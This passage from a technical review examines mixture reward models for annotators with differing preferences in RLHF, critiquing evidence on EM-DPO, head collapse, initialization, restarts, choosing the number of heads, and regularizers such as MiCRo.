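Matching groups of annotators doesn't show whether the reward functions agree. Comparing raw rewards doesn't either, because their zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose one head assigns rewards of 5 and 4 to the two responses to one prompt, and 1 and 0 to the two responses to another. A second head assigns 0 and $-1$, then 3 and 2. The raw rewards look unrelated, but the first response always scores 1 higher than the second, so both heads give it a 73% chance of being preferred on both prompts.

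A safer check is to run both heads on the same held-out comparisons and measure how often they favor different responses and how much their probabilities differ. Another option is to subtract each prompt's average reward before comparing the heads. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) does something similar with a mixture that infers rewards from movement paths. It centers the rewards over the available actions in each state, fixes their overall size, pairs the fitted rewards with the true ones in whichever order matches best, and then computes the error.

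Fixing the size of the rewards removes a difference that may matter. Two annotators can want the same things but differ in how consistently they choose them, and in a Bradley–Terry model the more consistent one has larger rewards. Zhu and colleagues therefore give each path both a reward class and a temperature, which measures how random its choices are. A mixture without temperatures may use two heads for the same taste, one for consistent annotators and one for inconsistent ones. These heads favor the same response almost every time but with different probabilities, so it is worth reporting both how often heads agree and how much their probabilities differ.

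### What unstable types do to a policy built on them

Chidambaram and colleagues use their types to train one policy that protects the worst-off. If $\pi_k$ is the best policy for type $k$ and $r_k$ its reward function, the regret of a policy $\pi$ for that type is

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi_k}[r_k]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[r_k],$$

and the aim is to make the largest regret as small as possible. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on the types. It trains a policy on all the comparisons, with each annotator weighted by responsibilities and type weights, then raises the weights of types with high regret and repeats. They assume that EM has identified the types correctly.

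On the opinion-poll data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO model and 3.54 for choosing among the heads at random. On the personality data, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14 and 6.26. But the algorithm protects the types that EM inferred, and the personality results list four types, although the simulated population had three personalities.

A different grouping changes whom the policy protects. If one run gives a 10% minority its own head and the next merges it with the majority, the second run's objective has no term for the minority. If a head has memorized one annotator, the policy may lower everyone else's reward to fit that person's labeling errors. If all the heads have become identical, a policy that is optimal for their shared reward has zero regret for every head, so a completely collapsed mixture gets a perfect score. Regret therefore has to be measured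 on people whose tastes are known independently, or at least on held-out annotators.

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change regret, because both expectations cover the same prompts and the constant cancels. It wouldn't cancel if the policy maximized the smallest raw reward across types, as in MaxMin-RLHF, so the type that appears worst off there could depend on an arbitrary constant. Regret still depends on scale, since doubling one head's rewards doubles its regret.

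### Counting the heads that matter

The effective number of heads summarizes the mixture weights:

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log\eta_k\Big).$$

The effective number of components, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the mixture weights, is 4 for four equal weights and about 1.2 for weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. A low value isn't always a failure, because the correct value for a population split 90% to 10% is about 1.4. A high value doesn't rule out collapse either, since four identical heads with equal weights also score 4.

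Responsibilities can expose the identical heads. Write $H(\cdot)$ for the entropy, the sum in the formula above with its minus sign, and subtract the average entropy of the annotators' responsibilities before taking the exponential:

$$\exp\Big(H(\eta)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(\gamma_i)\Big).$$

When the heads are identical, every annotator's responsibilities equal the mixture weights, so the two terms cancel and the score is 1. With four equally common and clearly separated groups, the score is 4. However, the score exaggerates small differences between heads when annotators have long records, because the responsibilities then approach 0 or 1.

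That leaves the disagreement between heads on held-out comparisons as the most direct evidence. How much disagreement is enough to separate two types depends on training noise, which restarts can measure. If two heads in one run differ no more than a head differs from its match in another run, there is little reason to treat the two heads as different types.

Counting the heads that receive updates isn't enough either. In one of Sinha and Chatterjee's handwriting experiments, a routing rule trained both models in 798 of 800 rounds, yet all the clients picked the same model when they could choose freely by training loss. Under another rule, both models had become usable by round 612, and the final assignments were 95% correct under the best matching of models to groups. The same check on a reward mixture would be to freeze the heads, remove any penalty or forced assignment that kept them in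 use, and see which heads annotators are still assigned to.

### Held-out annotators and simple baselines

Held-out comparisons expose memorizing heads, but only held-out annotators show whether the types exist outside the training group. For a new annotator, one computes responsibilities $\gamma_{ik}$ from some of their comparisons and scores the rest, a set $T$, with

$$\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_{ik}\prod_{j\in T}p_k(i,j).$$

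The labels used to pick each person's head have to be separate from the labels used to test it. If an annotator's choices are coin tosses and four unrelated heads guess at random, the best of the four will still match about 61% of 20 test labels on average. A developer who picks heads on the test labels will therefore mistake chance agreement for personalization.

Two baselines help to interpret the score: a single head shared by everyone, and a separate head for each annotator. A mixture that can't beat the single head on new choices has either collapsed or found groups that don't matter for prediction. For a new person, the separate head is fitted on the same few comparisons that the mixture uses to compute responsibilities. If separate heads predict better than the mixture, people assigned to the same type differ in ways that the data can reveal. If they predict worse, pooling people was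 useful, though other groups might have worked as well. Comparing the mixture with random groups of the same sizes, each with its own head, would test the grouping itself.

Another baseline fits the mixture to data with the recorded choices randomly reassigned among annotators. This keeps the overall choice frequencies the same but removes each annotator's consistent taste, so any types the mixture finds are spurious, as is any advantage over a single head. Von Luxburg describes the same idea for clustering, where researchers shuffle each feature separately to create data without clusters.

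### Restarts and planted types

Refitting the model from different starting points is most informative when one compares both the final likelihoods and the groups from each run. Held-out likelihoods are better for this than training likelihoods, because heads that memorize training examples can raise the training likelihood.

| Final likelihoods | Groups | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| clearly different | different | some runs stopped at poor local optima |
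| nearly equal | different | the data don't favor one grouping, or preferences are continuous |
| clearly different | the same | the heads trained to different extents |
| nearly equal | the same | the result is reproducible, but could still be wrong |

The last row includes runs that all collapsed in the same way, as well as fits with the wrong $K$. Von Luxburg gives an example with three clusters, two of them close together. If k-means has two centers and always finds the best solution, it merges the close pair every time, so the result is perfectly stable even though it has too few clusters.

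Only simulated populations can show whether a stable answer is correct. Zhu and colleagues simulated paths on a grid from two reward classes and two temperatures, repeated each setting 50 times, and scored the assignments of 300 new paths with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). With ten actions per path, more training paths improved the reward estimates but hardly helped to classify new paths, because each path contained little information. Longer paths improved both the estimates and the classification. Annotators with few comparisons should be hard to classify for the same reason, so poor assignments don't prove that the heads are wrong.

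For a reward mixture, the best simulation keeps the real prompts, responses and number of comparisons per person and replaces only the choices with simulated ones. A developer who reports a minority type of 10% can simulate a type of that size, with realistic noise, and see how often training finds it. The reported type is doubtful if training rarely finds the simulated one. If training usually finds it, the method works on such data, but the real annotators may still not fall into types.

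### How many heads?

When a mixture model assumes the wrong shape for its components, collecting more data doesn't reveal the right number of them. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) shows this for Bayesian mixtures in which the assumed shape is slightly wrong. Under mild conditions, which Gaussian mixtures satisfy, the posterior probability of any fixed number of components goes to zero as the data grow, because more and more components are needed to approximate the true shape. If the analyst sets an upper limit, the posterior typically concentrates on that limit.

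The same mechanism could operate in preference data, although the theorem isn't about such data. Real people don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and people of one type still differ a little. With enough annotators, several heads will fit one such type better than a single head. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) adds that if the clusters are only notional, they have no meaningful true number. Kim and colleagues treat the number more as a practical decision, since each head leads to one robot policy that someone has to deploy.

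The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common way to choose. It adds a penalty for parameters to the misfit,

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\,\ell+d\log N,$$

where $\ell$ is the maximized log-likelihood, $d$ the number of free parameters and $N$ the number of independent records, here annotators. The lowest value wins. In simulations with 300 paths of 1,000 actions each, Zhu and colleagues recovered the exact numbers of reward classes and temperatures in 90% to 100% of repetitions, depending on the setting.

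The result was less certain for the real data, 140 autumn migrations by white storks. BIC favored four reward classes with three temperatures, but three reward classes were only 1.75 points behind, which by the usual approximation means odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favor of four. With a single temperature for all the birds, BIC would have favored three classes, so the number of reward classes depended on whether the model let the birds differ in consistency.

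BIC doesn't carry over well from the stork rewards, which had five features, to neural heads. With 1,500 annotators, BIC would accept another linear head on 4,096 features only if it raised the log-likelihood by about 15,000 nats, or 10 per annotator. In the brevity example, with ten comparisons per annotator, two correct heads gain only 1.28 nats per annotator over the pooled solution, so BIC would reject them. If the encoder isn't frozen, it is also unclear how many parameters BIC should count.

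Another approach is to choose the $K$ whose groups vary least between subsamples. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* supports this for well-separated clusters and a suitable initialization. But instability tends to rise with $K$ even in data with no clusters, so von Luxburg advises dividing the measured instability by the instability on data without structure. She says that in her experience this correction often has no effect, and that nobody had compared the variants thoroughly.

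Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of heads, $K$, with validation data from each known group. On both datasets, the reward margins peaked at $K=4$ or rose only slightly beyond it, while accuracy showed no trend. They concluded that four heads were best for both, which matches the four countries in the opinion polls but not the three simulated personalities in the other dataset.

The margins are weak evidence for four types. Doubling all of a head's rewards doubles its average margin without making it predict any more choices correctly. Each group's score also comes from its best head, and the largest of six values tends to exceed the largest of four even if the extra heads are no better. The flat accuracy suggests that the additional heads made little difference to predicted choices. Held-out likelihood would be a better criterion because it penalizes unwarranted confidence. A cautious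 developer would choose the smallest $K$ beyond which adding heads raises the likelihood on new annotators by no more than it varies between restarts.

### A test case with 21 annotators

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tested clustered reward models on real people's preferences, using the Reddit TL;DR summary comparisons, which include worker IDs. The training split had 53 workers and the test split 63, and they kept the 40 who appeared in both. The main experiment used 21 workers and the language model GPT-Neo-1.3B. They learned a vector of 16 numbers for each worker along with the reward model, divided the workers into two groups by these vectors, and trained a separate reward model for each group. This is simpler than EM because the groups don't change once the separate models start training.

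| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| One model for all 21 workers | 52.1% |
| Group 1 model | 53.2% |
| Group 2 model | 52.7% |

Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that the personalized models align better with each group, but the gains are 1.1 and 0.6 points, and all three models score close to the 50% expected by chance. In tests by Cai, Li and colleagues, a single reward model correctly predicted 67.8% of Reddit TLDR comparisons, so Shashidhar and colleagues' models had probably learned little about summaries, let alone about differences between workers. However, the group models made their gains with less training data than the pooled model, which counts in their favor.

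The paper doesn't report results for repeated runs or the number of test comparisons for the 21 workers. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of each score would be 0.5 points. The paper also gives only one overall score for the pooled model, not a score for each group, so the gains could mean that some workers are easier to predict. Because the same workers appear in the training and test data, the experiment can't show whether the groups would help with new people.

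Shashidhar and colleagues also trained a version with eight numbers per worker, which allows a rough check of the vectors' stability. The most similar pairs they list for that version are workers 8 and 9, with a cosine similarity of 0.80, followed by workers 1 and 4 and workers 6 and 8. None of these pairs appears in their list for the 16-number version, which contains workers 3 and 5, at 0.45, and workers 5 and 15.

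Random vectors would also produce similarities of about this size. The 21 workers form 210 pairs, and about one pair would exceed 0.80 if the eight-number vectors pointed in random directions. With 16 numbers per worker, about seven pairs would exceed 0.45. A third version uses all 40 workers and 16 numbers each. Its highest listed similarity is 0.68, which about one of the 780 pairs would reach by chance. The workers may well have different tastes, but these vectors are poor evidence of it. Training reward models on random splits of the same 21 workers would show how often a one-point gain appears without any types.

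## Which initializations and warm starts prevent collapse?

A good initialization gives every head some annotators to learn from and divides the annotators by real differences in taste. No initialization method guarantees both for neural heads, and few papers compare several methods on the same data. Grouping the annotators first should be safer than initializing the heads randomly, but a bad grouping can persist throughout training.

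### Starting from heads or from assignments

EM alternates between updating heads and responsibilities, so it can start from either. For Gaussian mixtures, *Convergence and Optimality of the EM Algorithm Under Multi-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) covers starting from parameters close to the true ones and starting from preliminary labels that assign each data point to a component. When EM starts from labels, the theorem requires the product of the fraction of wrong labels and the largest squared distance between component means to be small.

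That theorem doesn't cover reward heads. EM does tolerate many wrong labels in the brevity example, though, where the two types pick the shorter answer 80% and 20% of the time. Suppose the preliminary labels put 60% of the annotators in the right group. The first M-step then produces heads that predict rates of 56% and 44%. The correct head's responsibility for an annotator who picked the shorter answer in eight of ten comparisons is 0.81, so the first E-step improves on the labels.

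Even random labels work in this example, because chance makes the groups slightly uneven. With 1,000 annotators, the first heads would typically give brevity weights of about 0.04 and $-0.04$, and full EM iterations would bring them close to the true 1.39 and $-1.39$ in about three rounds. Two copies of the pooled solution with weights of 0.0001 and $-0.0001$ would need about seven rounds. Random labels also produce heads whose rewards are similar in size, so neither head starts out fitting every annotator better and leaving the other without data. But a flexible head fits the noise in its own half of the data, and the next E-step may then keep the annotators in their random groups.

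### Random heads and restarts

The EM baseline in *The Sign Estimator* starts from random points around the pooled solution. The data come from 200 simulated people, each modeled on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to another, and a linear reward on 2,880 features approximated those probabilities. The training set had 4,000 users drawn from the 200 people, with five comparisons each. The aim was to recover the direction of the population's average weights, not types.

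With two clusters, EM came closer to the true average than the pooled solution did. With three or five, it did worse than with two. None of these versions matched the sign estimator, which ignores who made each choice. The paper suggests that EM declined with more clusters either because smaller clusters give noisier estimates or because EM stopped at spurious solutions.

The size of the data makes the first cause plausible. With five clusters, a head has at most 4,000 comparisons on average to estimate 2,880 weights. A linear head can usually fit even random labels when it has fewer than twice as many comparisons as weights (5,760 here). Five comparisons per person are also too few to assign someone to a type reliably. The simulated people differed by an average of 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a given answer. If one type picks an answer 55% of the time and the other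 45%, five choices identify the right type only 59% of the time, even with perfect heads. A better initialization would not fix the shortage of comparisons per head or per person.

The initialization probably didn't help, though. The noise added to each head has a length of about 1 spread over 2,880 dimensions, so only about 0.019 of it lies along the line between any two tastes. The initial groups are therefore close to random. A starved head, one that never left its starting point, could also have distorted the result, because the pseudocode returns an unweighted average of all the heads. The text describes an average weighted by users, which would avoid this.

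Random starts did better in a transport study. Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, fitted mixtures of choice models to 1,031 trips by 590 people and ran each version from ten starting points. They drew the starting tastes from a very wide range but took the shared coefficients from a single-class model. The estimated average value of time spent in a vehicle had a standard deviation across runs of 5% to 14% of its mean. More flexible models were more sensitive to the start. For cycling time, the figure was 5% to 10% when the classes lay on an evenly spaced grid and 15% to 33% when the spacing was free. These are population averages, which can stay stable even when the classes behind them change.

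A single start can miss a better solution. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses EM to estimate how reliable several language models are from their answers. In one setting, it ran EM from 25 starts on each of ten data splits, and 247 of the 250 runs reached the same solution. In another, the default start, with every reliability at 0.6, never reached the best solution. A start at 0.3 reached it on every split, and 19 of 20 random starts reached it on at least one split.

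For k-means with four well-separated and equally common clusters, a random start puts one center in each cluster only 9% of the time. If reward heads behaved the same way, ten restarts would have a 63% chance of including a good one, and a 95% chance would take 31 restarts. Those 31 restarts would take six and a half days on eight H100 GPUs, at the five hours per fit estimated earlier for EM-DPO, the EM algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues. It would take much less compute to run the restarts with linear heads on frozen features, keep the assignments with the best held-out likelihood, and train the full heads only from those.

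Restarts can be chosen systematically. Zhu and colleagues first estimate a single reward from all the movement paths. They then construct several sets of starting rewards, combine each with several sets of temperatures, and give every combination the same weight. They also include a baseline start. This covers the possibilities more evenly than random draws, but it relies on having few reward features.

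### Grouping the annotators first

The simplest way to group annotators is to run k-means on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model produces for a text. Chidambaram and colleagues average the RoBERTa-Large embeddings of all the texts an annotator preferred, then cluster the averages. This assumes that annotators with similar tastes prefer texts with similar embeddings. But annotators answer different questions, so their averages can differ because of topic alone. Subtracting the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's would remove much of this effect.

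Grouping people by their choices can also create types that don't exist. Suppose all annotators are indifferent to length and make one choice each. Grouping them by that choice gives one group that always picked the shorter answer and one that never did. With five comparisons each, grouping by majority gives one group that picked the shorter answer 69% of the time and one that did so 31% of the time. With 32 comparisons each, the rates are about 57% and 43%. Heads trained on those comparisons learn the false difference, and an E-step on the same comparisons seems to confirm it. To avoid this, a developer can form the groups from half of each person's comparisons and train the first heads on the other half.

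When all annotators judge the same items, their answers can be compared directly. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) turns each ranking into a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per pair of items, and groups the lists by spectral clustering. For each cluster, it calculates how often each item beats every other item, converts these frequencies into starting rewards by least squares, and refines the result with EM.

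Most preference datasets have too little overlap between annotators for this, but a developer could add a small set of comparisons that everyone answers. With 20 shared comparisons that all depend on brevity, two annotators of the same type agree on 13.6 on average and two of different types on 6.4. If only five of the 20 depend on brevity and both types favor the same answer 80% of the time on the rest, the averages are 13.6 and 11.8, each with a standard deviation of about 2. The shared comparisons therefore need to cover the disagreements that matter, which the developer may not know in advance.

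Another option is to cluster separate reward estimates for each annotator, as Liu and colleagues do. In the tests where their method beat k-means, it also beat a version of DBSCAN, which forms clusters from dense regions of points. The gap between its choices and the best ones was 80% smaller. The method works best when each annotator's comparisons cover all the features. Thirty-two comparisons from one annotator can't determine thousands of weights, so for language models the features would first have to be compressed to a few dimensions.

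A rougher measure needs no separate fit. It uses the residuals $y_{ij}-p_{ij}$ from the splitting condition, the gaps between an annotator's choices and the pooled solution's predictions. If $u_{ij}$ is the difference between the two responses' features in comparison $j$, then

$$g_i=\sum_j (y_{ij}-p_{ij})\,u_{ij}$$

is the direction in which annotator $i$'s choices pull the pooled solution. The direction in which these vectors vary most is a natural place to split the annotators, since a split raises the likelihood only when the variance exceeds the curvature. With many features and few annotators, however, that direction may be mostly noise.

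### How much does k-means contribute to EM-DPO?

The printed EM-DPO algorithm starts from identical copies with equal weights, which exact updates could never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues say they actually start from k-means assignments. They list sensitivity to initialization among their limitations, add that EM may converge to saddle points, and suggest starting instead from annotators' demographics or a language model's judgments. They report no runs from other starts.

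The main test is the opinion-poll experiment, based on the GlobalOpinionQA dataset. The 1,500 training users answered 32 questions each, and another 400 users were for testing. Britain supplied 15% of the users, Indonesia 20%, Mexico 30% and Pakistan 35%. The simulation drew each user's answer from their country's poll results and randomly chose another option as the rejected one. For example, a Mexican user supported using the army against drug traffickers with probability 84%. GPT-4 wrote ten rephrasings of every question, and the wordings used for training didn't appear in validation or testing.

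The k-means baseline splits the users into two clusters and trains a separate DPO model on each, while EM-DPO has four heads. Each table cell shows the accuracy and then the average reward margin of the model that suited that country best.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1%, 0.61 | 73.2%, 1.14 | 75.4%, 1.19 | 75.4%, 1.19 |
| K-means, then separate training | 70.2%, 0.75 | 71.8%, 1.23 | 74.7%, 1.31 | 76.5%, 1.16 |
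| EM-DPO | 71.0%, 0.85 | 71.5%, 1.47 | 74.7%, 1.56 | 76.7%, 1.62 |
| Separate models, true countries known | 70.3%, 0.73 | 74.0%, 1.30 | 73.8%, 1.23 | 77.9%, 1.18 |

EM-DPO's accuracy is within one percentage point of the k-means baseline's in every country. Average accuracy, weighted by the countries' shares, is 73.9% for the single model, 74.1% for k-means, 74.2% for EM-DPO and 74.8% for the models with true labels. For Indonesia and Mexico, both clustering methods do worse than the single model. Sampling error could account for the differences between k-means and EM-DPO. The standard error for Britain would be about 1 point even if the scores used every test comparison, and nearly 3 points if they used the 256 evaluation examples in the paper's list of settings.

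If EM-DPO starts from k-means assignments, its first M-step trains one model per cluster, as the k-means baseline does. The difference between their results therefore roughly measures what the later iterations added, which for accuracy is almost nothing. The comparison is imprecise because the baseline has two clusters and EM-DPO has four heads. The paper doesn't report how many clusters the k-means start used. If it used two, something else must have separated the remaining heads.

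EM-DPO's margins are 14% to 39% wider than those of the k-means baseline, and wider than those of the models trained on the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within the countries. Longer training could also explain the wider margins, since margins grow with training and EM-DPO made five passes through the data. Choosing the best of four heads, instead of the best of two, also favors EM-DPO. Training the baseline for the same number of passes, with four clusters, would show how much of the difference remains.

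In the personality experiment, EM seems to have contributed more. With three-way choices, the k-means baseline scored 56.0%, 56.2% and 59.1% on the three personalities, and EM-DPO scored 2.2 to 4.3 points higher on each. With binary choices, EM-DPO scored 2.9 points below k-means on the first personality, about the same on the second and 6.7 points higher on the third. Each user made only one choice, so k-means grouped people by the single phrase they picked, which is when it most easily creates false types. EM may simply have had more room to improve on a poor start.

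The paper doesn't compare the inferred groups with the true countries, so the GlobalOpinionQA accuracies can't show whether EM contributed meaningfully to the result, k-means accounted for nearly all of it, or neither method recovered the countries.

### Adding one head at a time

A developer can also build a model with $K$ heads from a fitted model with $K-1$ by copying one head, dividing its mixture weight between the two copies, moving them slightly apart and running EM on all the heads. Copying alone leaves the likelihood unchanged, so if moving the copies apart raises it, exact EM can't end below the smaller model's likelihood. Models trained from separate random starts may end below it. The vectors $g_i$, computed at each existing head for the annotators assigned to it, can help the developer choose which head to split and in which direction.

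This method assumes that the smaller model's groups are a sensible first division. If two heads have split a real type between them, adding a third doesn't necessarily correct the split. The new head may also gain the most likelihood by memorizing a few unusual annotators, so the developer should accept a split only if it improves predictions on held-out comparisons. Growing from one head to four means training ten heads instead of four, which takes 12.5 hours instead of five at the earlier estimate for EM-DPO. This is far less than 31 restarts would take, and it also produces the fits needed to choose $K$. Neither Chidambaram and colleagues nor Bohne and colleagues test this method.

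### Heads that already represent a preference

If a developer knows some attributes on which people disagree, each head can be initialized to model one of them. Chakraborty and colleagues had early success with a pretrained reward model for each group. Bohne and colleagues also allow pretrained experts, their name for the heads, in both of their methods. Mix-DPO uses the same mixture weights for every prompt, while MoE-DPO computes them with a gate, a small network that takes the prompt as input. The experts can continue training, or stay frozen while only the mixture weights change.

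Freezing the heads makes initialization much easier. The log-likelihood is then concave in the mixture weights, so exact EM reaches the best weights from any start where all weights are positive. Frozen heads can't become identical or memorize annotators, although a head that fits no annotators will still lose its weight, as it should. The model can then find only annotator types that one of its frozen heads already describes.

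With trainable experts, Bohne and colleagues avoid maximizing the marginal likelihood directly. They say that its gradients are highly unstable and that it hides which expert accounts for which comparison. Instead, they maximize a lower bound. For one comparison, with probabilities $p_k$ under the experts, mixture weights $w_k$ and responsibilities $q_k$, it is

$$\log\sum_k w_k p_k\;\ge\;\sum_k q_k\log\frac{w_k p_k}{q_k}.$$

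The two sides of the bound and their gradients with respect to the heads and weights are equal when $q_k=w_kp_k/\sum_l w_lp_l$, the usual E-step. Mix-DPO recomputes the responsibilities on every minibatch, so the bound alone shouldn't make its steps more stable than direct optimization or protect it from collapse. Any advantage would have to come from elsewhere in the algorithm, such as its separate updates of the experts, rewards and weights. Bohne and colleagues don't report a direct comparison.

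They also don't compare pretrained experts with untrained ones. The closest comparison is between three heads on a shared GPT-2 and three separate GPT-2 models, all trained to write movie reviews. The scores are for text from the whole mixture.

| Model | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO model | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Shared GPT-2, learned weights | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
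| Shared GPT-2, weights fixed at one third | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Three separate GPT-2 models | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.232 |

The separate models do slightly better on two of the three measures. The main text gives their grammar score as 0.465, twice the appendix's figure of 0.232. The appendix describes them as fine-tuned for particular rewards, but the main text describes them as copies of one fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether they were specialized at the start. They also share no parameters, and this, rather than pretraining, could explain their better scores.

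The MoE-DPO experiment gives some evidence that a warm-started gate can be useful even when its pretraining is imperfect. Bohne and colleagues combined movie and book reviews and pretrained the gate to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, with about 65% accuracy. With the gate frozen, the sentiment scores were 0.638 for movies and 0.709 for books, compared with 0.603 and 0.648 for a single model. When the gate kept learning, the book score rose to 0.734 and the movie score stayed the same. But there was no run with an untrained gate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warm start was necessary. The result also may not carry over to mixtures over annotator types, because an annotator's type is hidden, while the prompt shows whether a review is about a movie or a book.

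### How a start can fix the types in advance

Suppose a developer pretrains one head to prefer formal answers and the other to prefer casual ones, but the annotators disagree about length and don't care about formality. Each head then receives about equal numbers of annotators who like short answers and annotators who like long ones, so both heads lose their pretrained preference and move toward the pooled solution. Chance differences between the groups may still separate the heads by length later, but the pretraining hasn't helped, and the heads may stay nearly identical for many iterations.

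If annotators disagree about both formality and length, heads that start out split by formality can stay that way even when length matters more. With many comparisons per person, the evidence about formality pushes the responsibilities close to 0 or 1. A small difference in how the heads score length then changes almost no one's assignment, so EM cannot enlarge it. The final groups look well separated and reappear on every run from the same start, although a split by length would have a higher likelihood.

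Starting from demographics carries the same risk. If the initial groups are countries, EM may return countries even when age or education divides people more sharply, so agreement between the initial and final groups is weak evidence that the groups are right. A developer can test this by moving a random fifth of the annotators to the wrong groups before training. If EM doesn't move most of them back, the initialization is determining the result. If it does, the groups are at least stable, but the developer can only find out whether another division fits better by starting from something other than country.

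## Do regularizers keep all the heads in use?

Regularizers can keep some weight on every head, but most of them do nothing to make the heads different. Identical heads with equal weights satisfy a balancing penalty perfectly. If the penalty is strong and the annotator types differ in size, it can split the majority between two heads and leave the minority without one. The evidence favors weak penalties, although very few published studies compare the same reward mixture trained with and without a penalty.

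### A prior on the mixture weights

A Dirichlet prior is a probability distribution over lists of weights that sum to one. With the same parameter $a$ for every head, it adds $(a-1)\sum_k\log\eta_k$ to the log-likelihood, and the M-step for the weights becomes

$$\eta_k\leftarrow\frac{\sum_i\gamma_{ik}+a-1}{N+K(a-1)}.$$

For $a$ above 1, the prior amounts to adding $a-1$ imaginary annotators to each head. With 1,000 real annotators and two heads, a head that nobody uses keeps a weight of 0.001 if $a=2$ and 0.083 if $a=101$. This limits how much the weights can reinforce one head's lead. With $a=101$, they contribute odds of at most 11 to 1, however long EM runs. But the prior doesn't change the likelihoods, so a head that trails by 5 nats on every annotator still does. Under hard assignment without mixture weights, the prior has no effect. Values of $a$ below 1 favor emptying heads, which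 may help when $K$ is too large.

Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, mention a penalty of $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform}\,\|\,\eta)$. It equals $-\tfrac{\lambda}{K}\sum_k\log\eta_k$ plus a constant, so it is equivalent to a Dirichlet prior. In their experiments, they penalize the gate instead.

### Balance on average and balance on every prompt

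In a model with a gate, let $g_k(x)$ be the weight on head $k$ for prompt $x$, and $\bar g_k$ its average over a batch or the whole dataset. Load balancing penalizes unequal averages. Three common versions are

$$\sum_k\Big(\bar g_k-\frac1K\Big)^2,\qquad K\sum_k h_k\,\bar g_k,\qquad \sum_k\bar g_k\log\bar g_k.$$

The middle regularizer comes from GShard, a large mixture-of-experts system, and *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) gives its formula. In the formula, $h_k$ is the share of inputs that the router actually sends to expert $k$. If $h_k=\bar g_k$, the regularizer becomes $K\sum_k\bar g_k^2$, which differs from the squared version only by a scale factor and an additive constant.

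MiCRo, the prompt-dependent mixture of Shen and colleagues, uses the entropy formula on each prompt separately and then averages:

$$\frac1n\sum_{x}\sum_k g_k(x)\log g_k(x).$$

Swapping the order of averaging changes what the penalty rewards. With two heads and two prompts, the values are:

| Gates on the two prompts | Entropy term on the average gate | MiCRo's term |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1): each head has its own prompt | −0.69, the minimum | 0, the maximum |
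| (½, ½) and (½, ½): no specialization | −0.69, the minimum | −0.69, the minimum |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0): one head has everything | 0, the maximum | 0, the maximum |

MiCRo's regularization term pushes the gate toward uniform weights on every prompt, and it gives perfect specialization and complete collapse the same value. Load balancing allows specialization but doesn't require it, because a gate that ignores the prompt can also have balanced averages.

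Load balancing becomes more like per-prompt balancing as batches shrink. In a batch of one, the average gate is that prompt's gate. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that small batches force the router to balance its load within each batch instead of across the whole dataset. In language models, *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found that balancing over the global batch gave better performance and more specialized experts than balancing within micro-batches, but made training 5.8% slower. A reward mixture has the same problem if a batch holds comparisons from only a few annotators, since the penalty then favors dividing those annotators evenly among the heads.

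### MiCRo

Shen and colleagues multiply their entropy term by 0.5, a large coefficient. Suppose annotators prefer one response to a prompt 80% of the time, and two heads predict that preference with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The best gate would put all its weight on the first head without the entropy term, but puts only 71% there with it, so the mixture predicts 63% instead of 80%. With ten heads, moving from a uniform gate to a fully confident one adds 1.15 nats per comparison to the loss, more than the 0.69 nats a model would lose by guessing at random. The heads can compensate by becoming more extreme, or by all learning to predict the popular choice, which would make them more alike.

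To test MiCRo, Shen and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) froze a three-billion-parameter reward model and trained linear heads on it, five for HelpSteer2 and ten for RPR. Both datasets score responses on several attributes, such as correctness or humor, and the training pairs mix preferences based on different attributes. With the best head chosen for each attribute, MiCRo averaged 81.1% accuracy on HelpSteer2 and 92.1% on RPR, compared with 76.3% and 65.9% for a single reward head. It also beat a mixture with fixed weights by a relative 1.1% and 5.5%.

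The scores of the individual heads on HelpSteer2 suggest that there were really only two kinds:

| Head | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.1% | 71.5% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 82.9% |
| 2 | 82.7% | 70.4% | 74.1% | 72.1% | 83.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 73.3% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 84.9% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 61.1% | 65.4% | 82.2% | 92.8% |
| 4 | 63.8% | 55.2% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 92.1% |

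Heads 3 and 5 alone would average 80.8%, almost as much as all five. On RPR, three of the ten heads (4, 8 and 9) would average 91.9%. Two heads with similar accuracy may still make different predictions. These subsets also look good partly because I picked them using the test scores.

The overlap may also accurately reflect the data, since the attributes are correlated and there may be only two or three distinct tastes. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions on held-out data are highly correlated.

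MiCRo reports no ablation of the penalty's coefficient, so it is unclear whether the penalty prevented a collapse, did nothing or made the heads more alike. In its experiments varying the number of heads, $K$, too few heads (one or five on RPR) lowered accuracy, while extra heads left it stable, and redundant heads tended to get low weights. More heads also made the router harder to train in the second stage.

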